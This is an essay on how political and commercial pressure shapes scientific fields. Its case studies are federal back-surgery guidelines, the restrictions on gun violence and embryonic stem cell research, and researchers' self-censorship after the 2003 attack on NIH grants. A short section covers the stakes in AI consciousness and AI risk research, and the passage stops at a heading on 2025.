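# What happens to a scientific field when its conclusions carry political stakes

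## How political stakes reach a research field

Research sometimes threatens people's income, power or firmly held beliefs, and those people may then target the research itself. An American dispute over back surgery in the 1990s is a well-documented example. The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which Congress created in 1989 to find out which treatments work, had a team review the studies on low back pain. The team found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae together, and reported that complications were common. Surgeons who performed fusions stood to lose income if insurers stopped paying for them. According to a Health Affairs history reprinted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, the surgeons' professional society attacked the review, one surgeon founded a lobbying group, and sympathetic members of the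 House of Representatives tried in 1995 to end the agency's funding. Meier's *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield* adds that a device maker sued unsuccessfully to block the agency's guideline on back pain, and that the agency survived with far less money and stopped issuing guidelines.

A field has political stakes when its answers could affect an identifiable group's money, power or convictions, and that group has some way to influence the field. The group can be a company defending its sales as well as a party defending its platform. Distortion is the difference between what a field studies, finds or publishes and what it would study, find or publish if nobody with a stake in the answer controlled its money, access or careers. High stakes do not prove distortion. The surgeons might have been right about flaws in the review, and researchers under heavy pressure may still report what they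 would have reported without it.

### Five points of entry

Pressure can affect the choice of a research question, the funding, the conduct of the study, its publication, and the use of its results in public decisions. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) is the fullest catalogue of how companies apply this pressure. It draws on 68 publications and finds that eight industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals and gambling, use much the same methods.

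Companies influence which questions get studied by using funding and political access to shape governments' research priorities, and by paying for "safe" research that draws attention away from the harms of their products. This doesn't require anyone to falsify anything, and it is the hardest kind of pressure to detect because there is no record of a study that nobody proposed.

Control over funding is a blunter way to influence research. Companies have tried to block funding for independent studies that might produce findings unfavorable to them, and legislators can target a whole discipline's funding. Between 2009 and 2012, prominent House Republicans tried three times to drastically cut or abolish the National Science Foundation's support for political science (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025, *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*).

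Once a study is under way, a sponsor may control its design and analysis, and an opponent may obstruct data collection or accuse the researcher of misconduct. Slesinger and Simm (2024), in *The Politicization of Research Ethics and Integrity*, describe a British academic who had published in favour of closing residential side streets to cars. In 2023 a shopkeeper released a video of her tearing down a poster for a petition against such schemes, and critics accused her of research misconduct, but her institution cleared her. Slesinger and Simm think that her behaviour may well have been unprofessional, but that her critics confused this with a breach of research integrity.

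Sponsors can withhold unfavorable results or fill journals with favorable ones. Once research is published, interested parties may dispute what the evidence means. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of what alcohol researchers have written about the industry, describes how the Portman Group, a British industry body, sought to pay five academics large fees for anonymous critiques of a World Health Organization summary of the evidence on alcohol policy. Tobacco companies worked with business coalitions that included the American Petroleum Institute and the National Rifle Association to change, by law, how officials must evaluate research before citing it in support of a policy, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* (2019).

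Most of the corporate strategies in the catalogue come late in this sequence. Of the 19 that Legg and colleagues identify, 13 concern how people interpret, spread, trust or apply research, not how researchers carry it out. (They collected publications about corporate influence, so their count covers which methods companies have used but doesn't measure how often.) Late pressure can also affect earlier stages, as when the back surgeons' dispute over the use of one finding changed what the agency would produce. The surgeons objected to a guideline that an outside panel had written without any agency official in the room, but their campaign affected the agency's budget. Congress renewed the agency in 1999 with overwhelming support and a new name, according to *AHCPR And The Changing Politics Of Health Services Research* (2003), while the trade magazine Managed Care reported that lawmakers meant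 to steer it away from guidelines altogether.

Most of this pressure comes from governments and legislators, companies, and philanthropic funders, each of which controls different things. Governments and legislators control public budgets, the appointment of officials and the law. They can forbid certain uses of public money, as Congress did when it restricted federal gun violence research through the Dickey Amendment. Companies control their own research spending, many jobs, and often the product or data that a researcher needs to examine. They can also shift a field's findings without corrupting anyone, by funding honest researchers whose methods already tend to give the answer the company wants. This practice is known as industrial selection. Philanthropic funders have no legal authority and seldom own what is being studied. They influence a field by choosing which topics and people to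 fund, and they have the most influence in a young field with few other funders.

These actors also use one another's resources. In 2023 an Estonian think tank, which a conservative party had helped found and fund, wanted to survey young women about childlessness. It had no right to their contact details, but the University of Tartu did. Slesinger and Simm report that a dean who sat on the think tank's council signed a contract on the university's behalf, against its lawyer's advice. After the scandal broke, thousands of Estonians opted out of all future research.

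### How the United States government awards a research grant

Many of the best-documented cases involve American federal grants, which normally pass through four stages. First, Congress appropriates the money. The president sends a request for each budget account, the House and Senate appropriations committees draft their own bills, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result. The accounts are broad (Furnas and colleagues count 171 for science and research, across 27 agencies), so Congress ordinarily funds programmes and leaves the choice of studies to others. But it can add an appropriations rider, a condition in a spending law that limits what the money may be used for.

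The agency then publishes a description of the work it wants to support and invites proposals. Peers, who are independent experts in the subject, read and score the proposals. Officials make the final decision, usually relying mainly on the scores but with some freedom to fill a gap or balance a portfolio. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has a budget of more than $40 billion, a proposal goes through several rounds of screening and expert review (Mogensen, *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge of NIH*).

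Grants are a smaller part of federal science funding than university researchers tend to assume. In data from Furnas and colleagues, they usually made up 7 to 24 percent of the money Congress appropriated for science and research, and much of the rest went to contractors. Grants matter so much because they supply most of the federal research money that reaches universities.

Since 2025 the White House and its critics have been fighting over the last stage. An executive order of August 2025 told agency heads to have a senior political appointee review grants for consistency with "agency priorities and the national interest", and allowed peer review to continue only as advice, according to the University of Michigan. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules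 giving political appointees final say*). Congress blocked those rules until 11 December 2026, and AIBS, an association of biologists, calls for an extension in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). In September the White House dropped a separate plan for a committee with power over NIH grants after senior Senate appropriators objected, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott (2026) warned in *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* that the plan could return in another form.

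The peer reviewers' scores also matter because they leave a record. Someone who knows the scores can tell when an official has passed over a highly rated proposal. An NIH plan to keep the scores secret, which SEJ's *NIH Plan To Keep Peer-Review Scores For Grants Secret Draws Concern* (2026) noted in August, would weaken that check.

### Setting priorities and distorting a field

Political control of research money is not improper in itself. Taxpayers pay for the work, their representatives answer for the spending, and peer reviewers have no special authority on whether a country should care more about stroke or back pain. Slesinger and Simm also accept that when the public funds research for social ends, those ends are open to public argument.

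A workable test is whether the official would decide differently if they expected the opposite result. A legislator who moves money from back pain to stroke because stroke kills more people would do so whatever the back pain studies were going to find. If the legislator would fund those studies had they been expected to favour surgery, the decision depends on the expected answer rather than the value of the question.

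In 1993 three organisations of eye specialists attacked the same agency's large study of cataract surgery. According to the Health Affairs history, the attack ended when the same data proved useful to ophthalmologists, who used them to discredit a federal report alleging that inappropriate cataract surgery was widespread, and to get a consulting firm to withdraw a guideline that had led some insurers to refuse payment.

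The back surgery case is harder to judge. In the same letter, the surgeons' society criticised the review's methods and worried that insurers would use its conclusions to limit fusions. *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar, 1995), testimony from Congress's own audit office, reported praise for the agency's rigorous reviews of evidence but found the guidelines long, sometimes vague and not widely used by doctors. Those were respectable reasons for a legislator to vote to trim the programme. But the guidelines cost about $6 million a year out of a budget of about $163 million, and the campaign was against the whole agency. This suggests that the review's unwelcome conclusions motivated the campaign, though not conclusively, since many House Republicans already distrusted the agency on other grounds.

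The test should allow a funder to refuse money for a study whose answer everyone can predict, because nobody would learn anything from it. Refusing because the answer would be unwelcome counts against the decision. Objections to a study's method, such as harm to the people or animals in it, also pass the test if the objector would raise them whatever the study was likely to find.

### The missing baseline

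Distortion is the difference between a field as it is and as it would have been without political pressure. Nobody can observe the latter, so every estimate of distortion relies on a substitute for it.

One substitute is a comparable topic. If two causes of death kill similar numbers of people and only one has organised opponents, the difference in their funding and number of papers may reflect the opposition, but it may also reflect that one is easier to study. Another approach follows a single field before and after a political event. The agency in the back surgery case had published 16 guidelines by July 1995, had six more under way, and soon afterwards gave up the work. But Jaggar reports that the agency was already planning to change how it made guidelines, so some of what followed might have happened without the surgeons. A third approach compares researchers targeted by a political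 attack with similar colleagues who were not. This deals better with events that affect everyone at once, but it tends to understate the damage, because the two groups look alike if the colleagues also take fright.

Federal budgets from 1980 to 2020 do not support the popular belief that Republicans cut American science funding and Democrats protect it. Furnas and colleagues found that, allowing for the size of the federal budget, the average science account received about $150 million more in years when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under a Republican president. When they added further controls, including the deficit, unemployment and election years, the estimates kept their direction and rough size but were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence that Republican control meant larger research budgets is weak. They acknowledge that party control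 changed too few times in 40 years to show cause and effect. Their data also stop before the budget proposals of the second Trump administration, which called for deep cuts.

They also looked at federal grants from 1952 to 2019 and found that the shares going to different fields barely changed with party control of Congress. This is only partly reassuring, because the categories are as broad as "medical and health sciences", and research on gun violence could disappear entirely without visibly changing the total for a category of that size. In the same article, they note that largely Republican legislators sponsored the riders limiting federal money for gun violence and embryonic stem cell research. The same people can support generous science budgets and restrict research on specific topics, so a search for distortion has to look at particular topics rather than total science funding.

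The events of 2026 did not divide simply along party lines either. *OMB Grant Rule Freeze Signed Into Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) reports that a Republican Congress blocked a Republican administration's grant rules, by 90 votes to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. Those margins overstate support for peer review, since the same bill kept the government open and the House had first passed a version without the block.

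### Two fields of AI research

AI consciousness researchers study whether AI systems have or could have experiences, and what would follow morally. If they concluded that some systems do, the companies that train, copy and delete those systems would face demands for restraint and perhaps new legal duties. People who believe that only living things can feel would see a deep conviction overturned, while campaigners for AI welfare would gain standing. A firm negative answer would relieve the companies of those demands, disappoint users who have grown attached to a chatbot, and leave the field's researchers and funders with much less to do. Companies have commercial interests on both sides, because a hint of inner life can attract customers even where proof of it would bring regulation. Continued uncertainty mostly favours current practice, unless lawmakers act on the mere possibility of AI consciousness.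 Some state legislators have tried to close the question with exclusion bills, which deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious, or both. If the systems do have experiences, they stand to lose most from a wrong answer, and they have no say in the research.

AI risk research is the study of whether and how AI systems could cause serious harm, from present harms to loss of human control, and how to prevent it. A finding of grave danger would strengthen the case for limits on the most advanced systems, which would hurt the companies building them, their investors, and governments that see AI as a contest with rival states. Large companies might still profit from strict rules if smaller competitors could not afford to comply. A finding that the danger is slight would please most of those groups and hurt people who have staked careers, donations and reputations on the warning.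 If the serious harms turn out to be fraud or discrimination by systems already in use, attention and money would move away from those who study loss of control. If technical fixes work well, the companies that own them would have a reason to keep building AI systems. Testing a leading model from the inside requires its developer's permission, so a company with a great deal to lose also controls access to much of the evidence.

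## When legislators restrict the money: gun violence and stem cells

Two appropriations riders named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, became law in 1996. One barred the federal health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. The other barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury prevention money to promote gun control. Scientists could still study either subject with other funding, and the second rider still allowed the CDC to fund studies of guns. Stem cell research recovered much faster than gun violence research. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell well behind after President George W. Bush limited federal support in 2001, but had mostly caught up by 2007. Gun violence researchers waited from 1996 until 2020 for Congress to fund them regularly again.

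### How the CDC stopped funding gun research

In the early 1990s the CDC funded studies of what made shooting deaths more likely, similar to other researchers' work on car crashes. The best known is *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (1993), by the emergency physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues. They matched each person killed at home in three urban counties with a neighbour of the same sex and race and a similar age, and asked about guns in both households. Across 388 matched pairs, the odds of homicide were 2.7 times as high in households with a gun (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.4), after adjusting for drug use, earlier fights in the home and several other differences.

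This design leaves room for doubt, because people with reason to fear an attack may buy a gun for that reason, and some of the neighbours may have denied owning one. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, attacked the agency as well as the findings. Kellermann and Rivara recall in *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* (2013) that supporters of gun rights in Congress tried to abolish the CDC's whole injury centre. They failed, but the spending law of September 1996 contained Dickey's rider. Betz, Ranney and Wintemute recount in *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* (2016) that the NRA supported Dickey and lobbied for his clause, under which no CDC funds "may be used to advocate or promote gun control".

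The same law set aside $2.6 million of the CDC's budget for research on traumatic brain injury. The agency had spent the same amount on firearm injury research the year before, according to *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding* by Giffords, a group that campaigns for gun control.

The agency had practical reasons to stop funding work that the law allowed. Nobody had defined "promote", and a finding like Kellermann's could look like an argument for gun control however carefully the authors worded it. An official who approved such a study put the injury centre's budget at risk, and could avoid that risk by turning the study down. Kellermann and Rivara write that no federal employee was willing to risk a career or the agency's funding to find out what was permitted. With the $2.6 million gone, any new gun study would also have had to take money from work on drownings,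 fires or car crashes.

Betz and colleagues call the result a chilling effect, which means that researchers avoid lawful work because they fear the consequences. In this case, the officials who awarded the grants became afraid before the researchers did. By 2011 Congress had applied similar wording to the NIH.

The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, continued to fund studies of criminal justice approaches to gun violence (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026, *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*). In their sample of federally funded papers, 57 percent of those with health agency money dealt with suicide, compared with 4 of the 60 that the justice institute had supported. The institute came nowhere near replacing the money lost through the restrictions on health agencies. Even if it had replaced all of it, restricting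 only those agencies could have shifted research away from suicide, which accounts for most American gun deaths.

Campaigners and journalists often say that funding fell by 96 percent. That figure comes from *Access Denied*, a report that the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns published in January 2013. It refers to the drop in the CDC's spending on firearm injury prevention, from about $2.6 million in 1996 to about $100,000 in 2012. It covers only that budget line, which was small to begin with, and leaves out the National Institute of Justice and the NIH. It is not an estimate of how many studies disappeared.

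### Whether the research was advocacy

Opponents of the research think the field brought this on itself. *Don't Shed Tears for Gun Researchers Losing Federal Money*, an article on the pro-gun news site Bearing Arms, stresses that the rider barred only advocacy and accuses the CDC of "malicious compliance", or applying a rule too broadly in order to discredit it. It also calls the research done without federal money too biased to be useful, and complains that anyone who publishes a contrary result faces professional attacks.

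Its main evidence is a remark that Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury centre, made to The Washington Post in 1994. He wanted to revolutionise how Americans looked at guns, as had happened with cigarettes, and ended with the words "dirty, deadly, and banned". Rosenberg was describing what had become of smoking, so critics go too far when they present the remark as a call to ban guns, as they often do. The remark was still damaging, because an official who hopes Americans will come to see guns as they see cigarettes has announced what the research is supposed to achieve. A legislator could reasonably wonder which research proposals such an official would turn down.

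The "malicious compliance" charge is weaker. Both sides agree that the rider did not prohibit research, and Giffords blames the lack of money. Congress had just moved the CDC's entire gun research budget elsewhere, so the agency hardly needed to exaggerate to conclude that Congress wanted the work to end.

The rider also restricted advocacy for gun control but not for looser gun laws. A rule meant to keep advocacy out of science would have covered both. It is hard to believe that the same legislators would have taken away the $2.6 million if Kellermann's team had found that a gun in the home made homicide less likely. By the test of whether officials would decide the same way when expecting the opposite result, the legislators based their decision on the research's conclusions.

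The evidence on whether the studies were biased is mixed. *Associations between Gun Ownership and Firearm Homicide Rates in US States* reports that earlier research more or less agrees that firearm homicide rises with gun ownership, although more recent American studies found a weaker link with homicide and a stronger one with suicide. A National Research Council panel that reviewed the field in *Firearms and Violence* (2005) concluded that existing studies could not show whether gun ownership causes violence or prevents it, and wanted better data and more research. Critics cite the weakness of the evidence as a reason to cut funding, but the main public health agency had by then spent most of a decade not collecting it.

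### How large the gap was

The most cited estimate of the shortfall comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*. They took the 30 leading specific causes of death in the United States and asked how much research each would attract if death rates alone decided the matter. For each cause they collected the death rate from 2004 to 2014, and the number of papers in MEDLINE (a large index of medical journals) and total federal research funding from 2004 to 2015. They then took logarithms and fitted a straight line:

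log(funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

Using logarithms keeps heart disease and cancer from dominating the fit and turns each cause's distance from the line into a ratio of actual to predicted funding. A second regression did the same for the number of papers.

For gun violence, the regressions predicted $1.4 billion in funding and 38,897 papers. The field actually received $22 million (1.6 percent of the prediction) and published 1,738 papers (4.5 percent). Sepsis killed about as many people, yet gun violence research had about 0.7 percent as much funding as sepsis research and 4 percent as many papers. Relative to deaths, gun violence had the fewest papers of all 30 causes and the second least funding, after falls.

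Gun researchers published nearly three times as many papers per federal dollar as the regressions imply, so much of their work must have relied on foundations, university salaries or no dedicated money.

It is much less clear how much of the gap the rider caused. Stark and Shah studied only years after 1996, so they could not compare the periods before and after the rider. They matched causes of death to papers' subject headings by hand, and the funding database's categories only partly followed those headings. The totals also depend on what counts as gun research. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, puts average federal spending from 2005 to 2015 at under $500,000 a year, while Stark and Shah's total works out to about $1.8 million a year, though both figures are far below the predicted amount.

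Falls are the best reason for caution about blaming politics for the whole shortfall. Research on falls received even less money relative to deaths than gun research did, though no lobby campaigns against it. Injuries have long attracted less research than diseases, and Stark and Shah support this with a 1986 article, published ten years before the rider. But car crashes and poisonings are injuries too, and research on both received more money relative to deaths than gun research did. The general neglect of injury therefore probably explains some of the shortfall and politics some of the rest, but nobody has measured how much. Deaths are also a crude guide to the value of research, and here they probably understate the gap, since gun victims tend to be young and far more people survive a shooting than die from one.

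Separating the rider's effect from older neglect requires a comparison over time. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (2013), Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues compared papers on firearms and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after the rider. According to Stark and Shah's summary, the number of gun papers rose between 1991 and 2010, but by less than expected. The 96 percent fall in CDC money might suggest a much larger effect.

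*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found a longer cycle in which publications rose, began a decade-long decline around the turn of the century, and then rose again. The same pattern appeared in the clinical, life and social sciences. The decline may mean that the funding restrictions discouraged even researchers who had never depended on the CDC. It may also reflect the steep fall in gun homicides after 1993, which made the subject less urgent. The later increase began well before Congress restored the funding.

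### Federal money returns in 2020 and shrinks in 2025

In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, President Barack Obama tried to revive federal research on gun violence without Congress. He issued a presidential memorandum directing the CDC and other health agencies to study its causes. According to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, the NIH then used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time. It had funded three studies explicitly about firearm injury by the time Betz and colleagues wrote in 2016.

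The CDC had permission to study gun violence but no money to do it. Obama asked Congress for $10 million, but Jack Kingston, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget, said he would oppose the request (Beckett, 2014, *Republicans Say No to CDC Gun Violence Research*).

Congress stated in 2018 that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence. It then provided $25 million in the fiscal year 2020 budget, to be split evenly between the CDC and the NIH. The Trace counted at least $137.1 million in federal awards for 127 projects from 2020 to 2024, compared with $24.5 million in the previous five years. The new annual rate was still only about a quarter of what Stark and Shah's regression predicts for a cause with this many deaths.

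Research activity grew too. A 2024 study in JAMA Surgery, which shared several authors with the Lin paper, found that clinical trials on firearm injury prevention increased by 90 percent between 2017–19 and 2020–22, and publications by 86 percent. The new appropriation can't be credited with all of this growth. Most of the first projects received their grants in September 2020, and a study usually takes more than a year or two to reach print, so many of the papers must have started with other funding. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway.

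The renewed funding favoured some questions over others. Of the 127 projects, 57 concerned children and 36 concerned suicide, while only three dealt with red flag laws, which let courts temporarily disarm people they consider dangerous. Neither the CDC nor the NIH funded any study of how guns pass from legal sale into the black market, although leading researchers had named this a priority in 2018. The Trace did not count grants from the justice institute, which may fill part of the gap. Because Congress kept the rider in its annual spending laws, officials and applicants still had reason to prefer topics that do not sound like gun control. The funding was also insecure. In November 2023 the House voted, largely along party lines, to restore the freeze, but the effort stalled.

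In 2025 the threat came from the executive branch. The Trump administration ended millions of dollars in gun research grants already awarded, and the CDC, the NIH, the National Institute of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security limited or stopped their calls for new proposals, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Annual Report '25*. The cuts were part of a campaign that went far beyond gun research. ProPublica found that the NIH terminated more than 1,450 grants of all kinds within months of Donald Trump's return to office, after terminating fewer than five since 2012 for breaking its terms.

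Layoffs at the CDC also removed an estimated three-quarters of the staff of its Division of Violence Prevention and dozens of employees in the unit that runs its database of gun deaths and injuries, according to the University of Michigan. The Justice Department cut 69 grants for local violence prevention programmes, worth a total of $158 million, The Japan Times (2025) reported. News reports often gave this larger figure for the cuts, but it is separate from the research losses.

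The White House also asked Congress to abolish the National Center for Injury Prevention and Control, the CDC centre that gun-rights legislators had tried to close in 1996. It argued that states could do the work more effectively (CT Mirror, 2026). Congress did not adopt the wider plan for cuts, and the health spending law of 3 February 2026 gave the health department 0.2 percent more than the year before (Congressional Research Service, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*). The administration tried again for 2027, and in October Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, judged that Congress would refuse again.

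Gun researchers' position in late 2026 is therefore roughly the reverse of what it was in 1996, when legislators took the money away and officials complied. Legislators are now protecting health budgets, while officials decide how much of the money reaches researchers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which accompanies its 2027 bill, directs agencies to award grants on time and to report every month on continuing grants whose next instalment is more than 14 days late. This exposes delays, but it cannot replace the specialists who used to run the programmes.

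### The limits on embryonic stem cell research

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, which makes them valuable for studying disease and perhaps for treating it. Obtaining them meant destroying a human embryo, which many Americans opposed on moral grounds. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Dickey's embryo rider effectively ruled out federal support. Lawyers in the Clinton administration then concluded that the rider did not cover research on cells that others had derived without federal funds, and in August 2000 the NIH invited proposals for such research.

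The new Bush administration put those proposals on hold. In August 2001 it announced a compromise that allowed federal money to support research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not on any created later. States, companies and donors could still pay for research on any line. This was the first federal funding the field had received. Many scientists still saw it as a restriction, because they had expected more and because mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which limited their use in treatment.

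Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to study the policy's effect. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy and counted later papers that cited them as follow-on research. Their comparison field was RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also emerged in 1998, caused similar excitement and faced no restrictions. They measured how much American output changed relative to foreign output in stem cells, compared with the same change in RNA interference. General trends, such as the growth of science in Asia, would affect both fields and so cancel out of the estimate.

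By this measure, American stem cell research was about 51 percent below its expected level in 2001, 59 percent below in 2002–03, and 29 percent below in 2004–07. The shortfall averaged 35 to 40 percent over the whole period and was largest in 2003. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that the field had recovered, though perhaps not completely.

Bush's policy alone does not easily explain the drop in 2001, because he did not announce it until August and papers take months to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged research as much as the policy did. Their result also depends somewhat on the comparison. When American research on human embryonic stem cells is compared with other kinds of stem cell research, the shortfall is clear only in 2002–03. They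 think this is because researchers who stopped using human embryonic cells switched to animal or adult cells, so the policy affected the comparison field too.

Universities with rich donors recovered best. Output at the top 25 American universities fell by an average of about 33 percent and returned almost to its expected level after 2003, while other institutions fell by 46 percent and had not fully recovered by 2007. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. It had to keep this work physically separate from anything with federal funding, and several of its scientists ran two laboratories. Some researchers did not think this was worth the trouble. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* quotes Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, as saying "I'm limiting my effort in this field."

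Working with foreign partners also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with colleagues abroad fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors were affected more. Britain, Israel and Singapore allowed the work, so an American with a collaborator there could move the restricted part of a project overseas.

State money arrived too late to explain the early recovery. In November 2004, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research and created a state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, to distribute it. Lawsuits held up the main bond sales until 2007. In December 2005, New Jersey became the first state to award research grants. California's agency later became a lasting source of support, and voters gave it another $5.5 billion in 2020.

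### Why stem cell research recovered sooner

The stem cell rules were strict but clear. A scientist could look up whether a cell line qualified and study other lines in a second laboratory with private equipment. The gun rider barred spending to promote gun control, and anyone could read that purpose into a study after the results came out, so careful bookkeeping could not protect researchers or officials.

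The federal government also funded stem cell research throughout. It spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005 and $88 million in 2008, and Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy. Gun researchers received very little money from the health agencies over the same period.

Replacement money was far easier to find for stem cell research, which promised cures. Patients' families, universities and biotechnology companies all stood to gain from it, and states hoped to attract a new industry. Gun violence research has few such backers, and companies that sell guns have the most obvious commercial interest in the subject. When California created a publicly funded firearm violence research centre at the University of California, Davis, in 2016, it provided $5 million over five years. Voters had approved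 600 times as much for stem cells. New Jersey later opened a centre too, and foundations became important funders. Cassandra Crifasi, who co-directs a gun violence centre at Johns Hopkins University, told The Trace that foundations still supplied most of her funding, but that federal grants made it easier to take time over a problem and examine several outcomes.

Working abroad was not much of an option for gun researchers either. Stem cells behave the same way in any country, but a study of American gun laws needs American data, much of which was never collected. The funding gap left firearm data so fragmented that it could support only narrow studies, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*. New money cannot recover surveys that nobody ran at the time, or quickly replace the researchers who chose other careers.

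Finally, a president could change the stem cell policy alone. Obama lifted Bush's limits by executive order in March 2009, less than eight years after they began. Dickey's embryo rider stayed in place, but scientists had long since learned to work around it. Four years later, Obama issued a memorandum on gun research, but Congress controlled the money and declined to provide any.

Part of the contrast between the two recoveries comes from how researchers measured them. Furman and colleagues compared US stem cell research with research in other countries and in a similar field, while the figures for gun research after 2020 only compare totals before and after. Gun research publications began to recover in the 2010s, when the CDC still had almost nothing to spend on the subject, but federal money took more than two decades to return.

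## How researchers censor themselves under scrutiny

Self-censorship is a researcher's own decision to reword, narrow or drop work because of a political threat. Researchers sometimes do this even when they have lost nothing. In 2003 members of Congress attacked a group of NIH grants, most of them for research on sex and drug use, but the NIH kept funding every one. Three years later, about half of the targeted researchers who answered a survey were removing sensitive words from their proposals, and some had abandoned whole subjects. The Dickey Amendment also frightened officials at the CDC, but in that case Congress had taken away their money for gun research too.

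### The attack on NIH grants in 2003

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed amending the NIH's spending bill to cancel five grants. Four of them concerned sexual behaviour, including studies of ageing men and of Asian sex workers without immigration papers. Toomey called the studies "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than research on devastating diseases. The amendment failed by two votes.

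That October, several Republicans asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, including Toomey's five. A committee staffer then sent the NIH the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants held by 157 investigators. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had compiled the list. Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore it, but Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant named. The reviewers found them all scientifically sound, and Zerhouni defended the grants to Congress in January 2004.

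Toomey claimed to be ranking diseases by importance, which legislators are entitled to do. But many of the listed grants dealt with behaviour that spreads HIV, so it is hard to see the list as an attempt to move money towards devastating diseases.

For *The Chilling Effect*, the sociologist Kempner (2008) asked the targeted researchers what they did next. She interviewed 30 of them between October 2005 and June 2006, including eight of the ten whose grants had come up in Congress. She used their answers to design a survey and sent it to all 162 targeted researchers (a few were on more than one list). Eighty-two (51 percent) replied.

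Seventy-one percent of the researchers agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, and 55 percent thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. Yet only 34 percent thought their own chances of NIH funding had fallen. According to Kempner, they believed they could still get grants because they had learned to write proposals that would not attract attention.

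### From rewording to dropping a topic

The easiest response was to change the wording. Fifty-one percent of respondents removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "bathhouses" from the titles and abstracts of later NIH proposals. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most researchers assumed that the coalition had compiled its list by searching the NIH's public grants database for keywords, so deleting those words was a sensible defence. NIH project officers, who advise applicants, often recommended it.

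Some researchers, about 7 percent, went further and reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, usually by avoiding stigmatised groups. One stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in monogamous heterosexual marriages. Another added abstinence to a study despite believing that research had already shown it did not work. Officials' advice could also go beyond wording, and one investigator said that following it honestly would have meant "doing a different project".

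A further 17 percent dropped studies or decided not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work had become politically impossible. One team had already received reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men, and put off revising it. Researchers also avoided topics such as abortion, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents.

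Rewording was three times as common as dropping a study, which makes sense because deleting a word takes a minute and protects against a keyword search, while giving up a topic can waste years of preparation. Researchers therefore have reason to drop a topic only when no wording would hide what they are studying. Most could not realistically find money elsewhere. A quarter said they had become more likely to look outside the NIH, but 74 of the 82 had already applied to it again, and interviewees explained that only federal grants could pay for studies on the scale they wanted.

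About a tenth of respondents said the attack had made them more committed to finishing and publicising their research, and some called their place on the list a badge of honour. These people also censored themselves. They did not differ from the rest in seniority or tenure, although a sample of 82 is too small to rule out such differences. Four respondents changed jobs or left academic research because of the controversy.

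### What the 2003 case can establish

Kempner's survey had no comparison group. Researchers often abandon proposals, and she did not ask similar scientists who were not on the list how many studies they had dropped over the same three years. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the researcher blamed the controversy for it. This excludes the ordinary tailoring of proposals to a funder's interests, but it makes the result depend on researchers' own explanations of decisions made two or three years earlier. She accepts that her study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes.

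The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. Eight researchers were enthusiastic about the study, while three refused to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data. As a rough lower limit, if none of the 80 people who did not reply had changed anything, about a quarter of all 162 would have removed words and about one in eight would have reframed or dropped a study, which would still be a large response given that nobody lost a grant in the attack.

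The figures also leave out everyone the coalition did not list. Graduate students choosing a subject and HIV researchers who narrowly escaped notice may have become more cautious after watching the episode. If so, comparing listed researchers with their unlisted colleagues would understate the effect.

### Vanishing words in 2025

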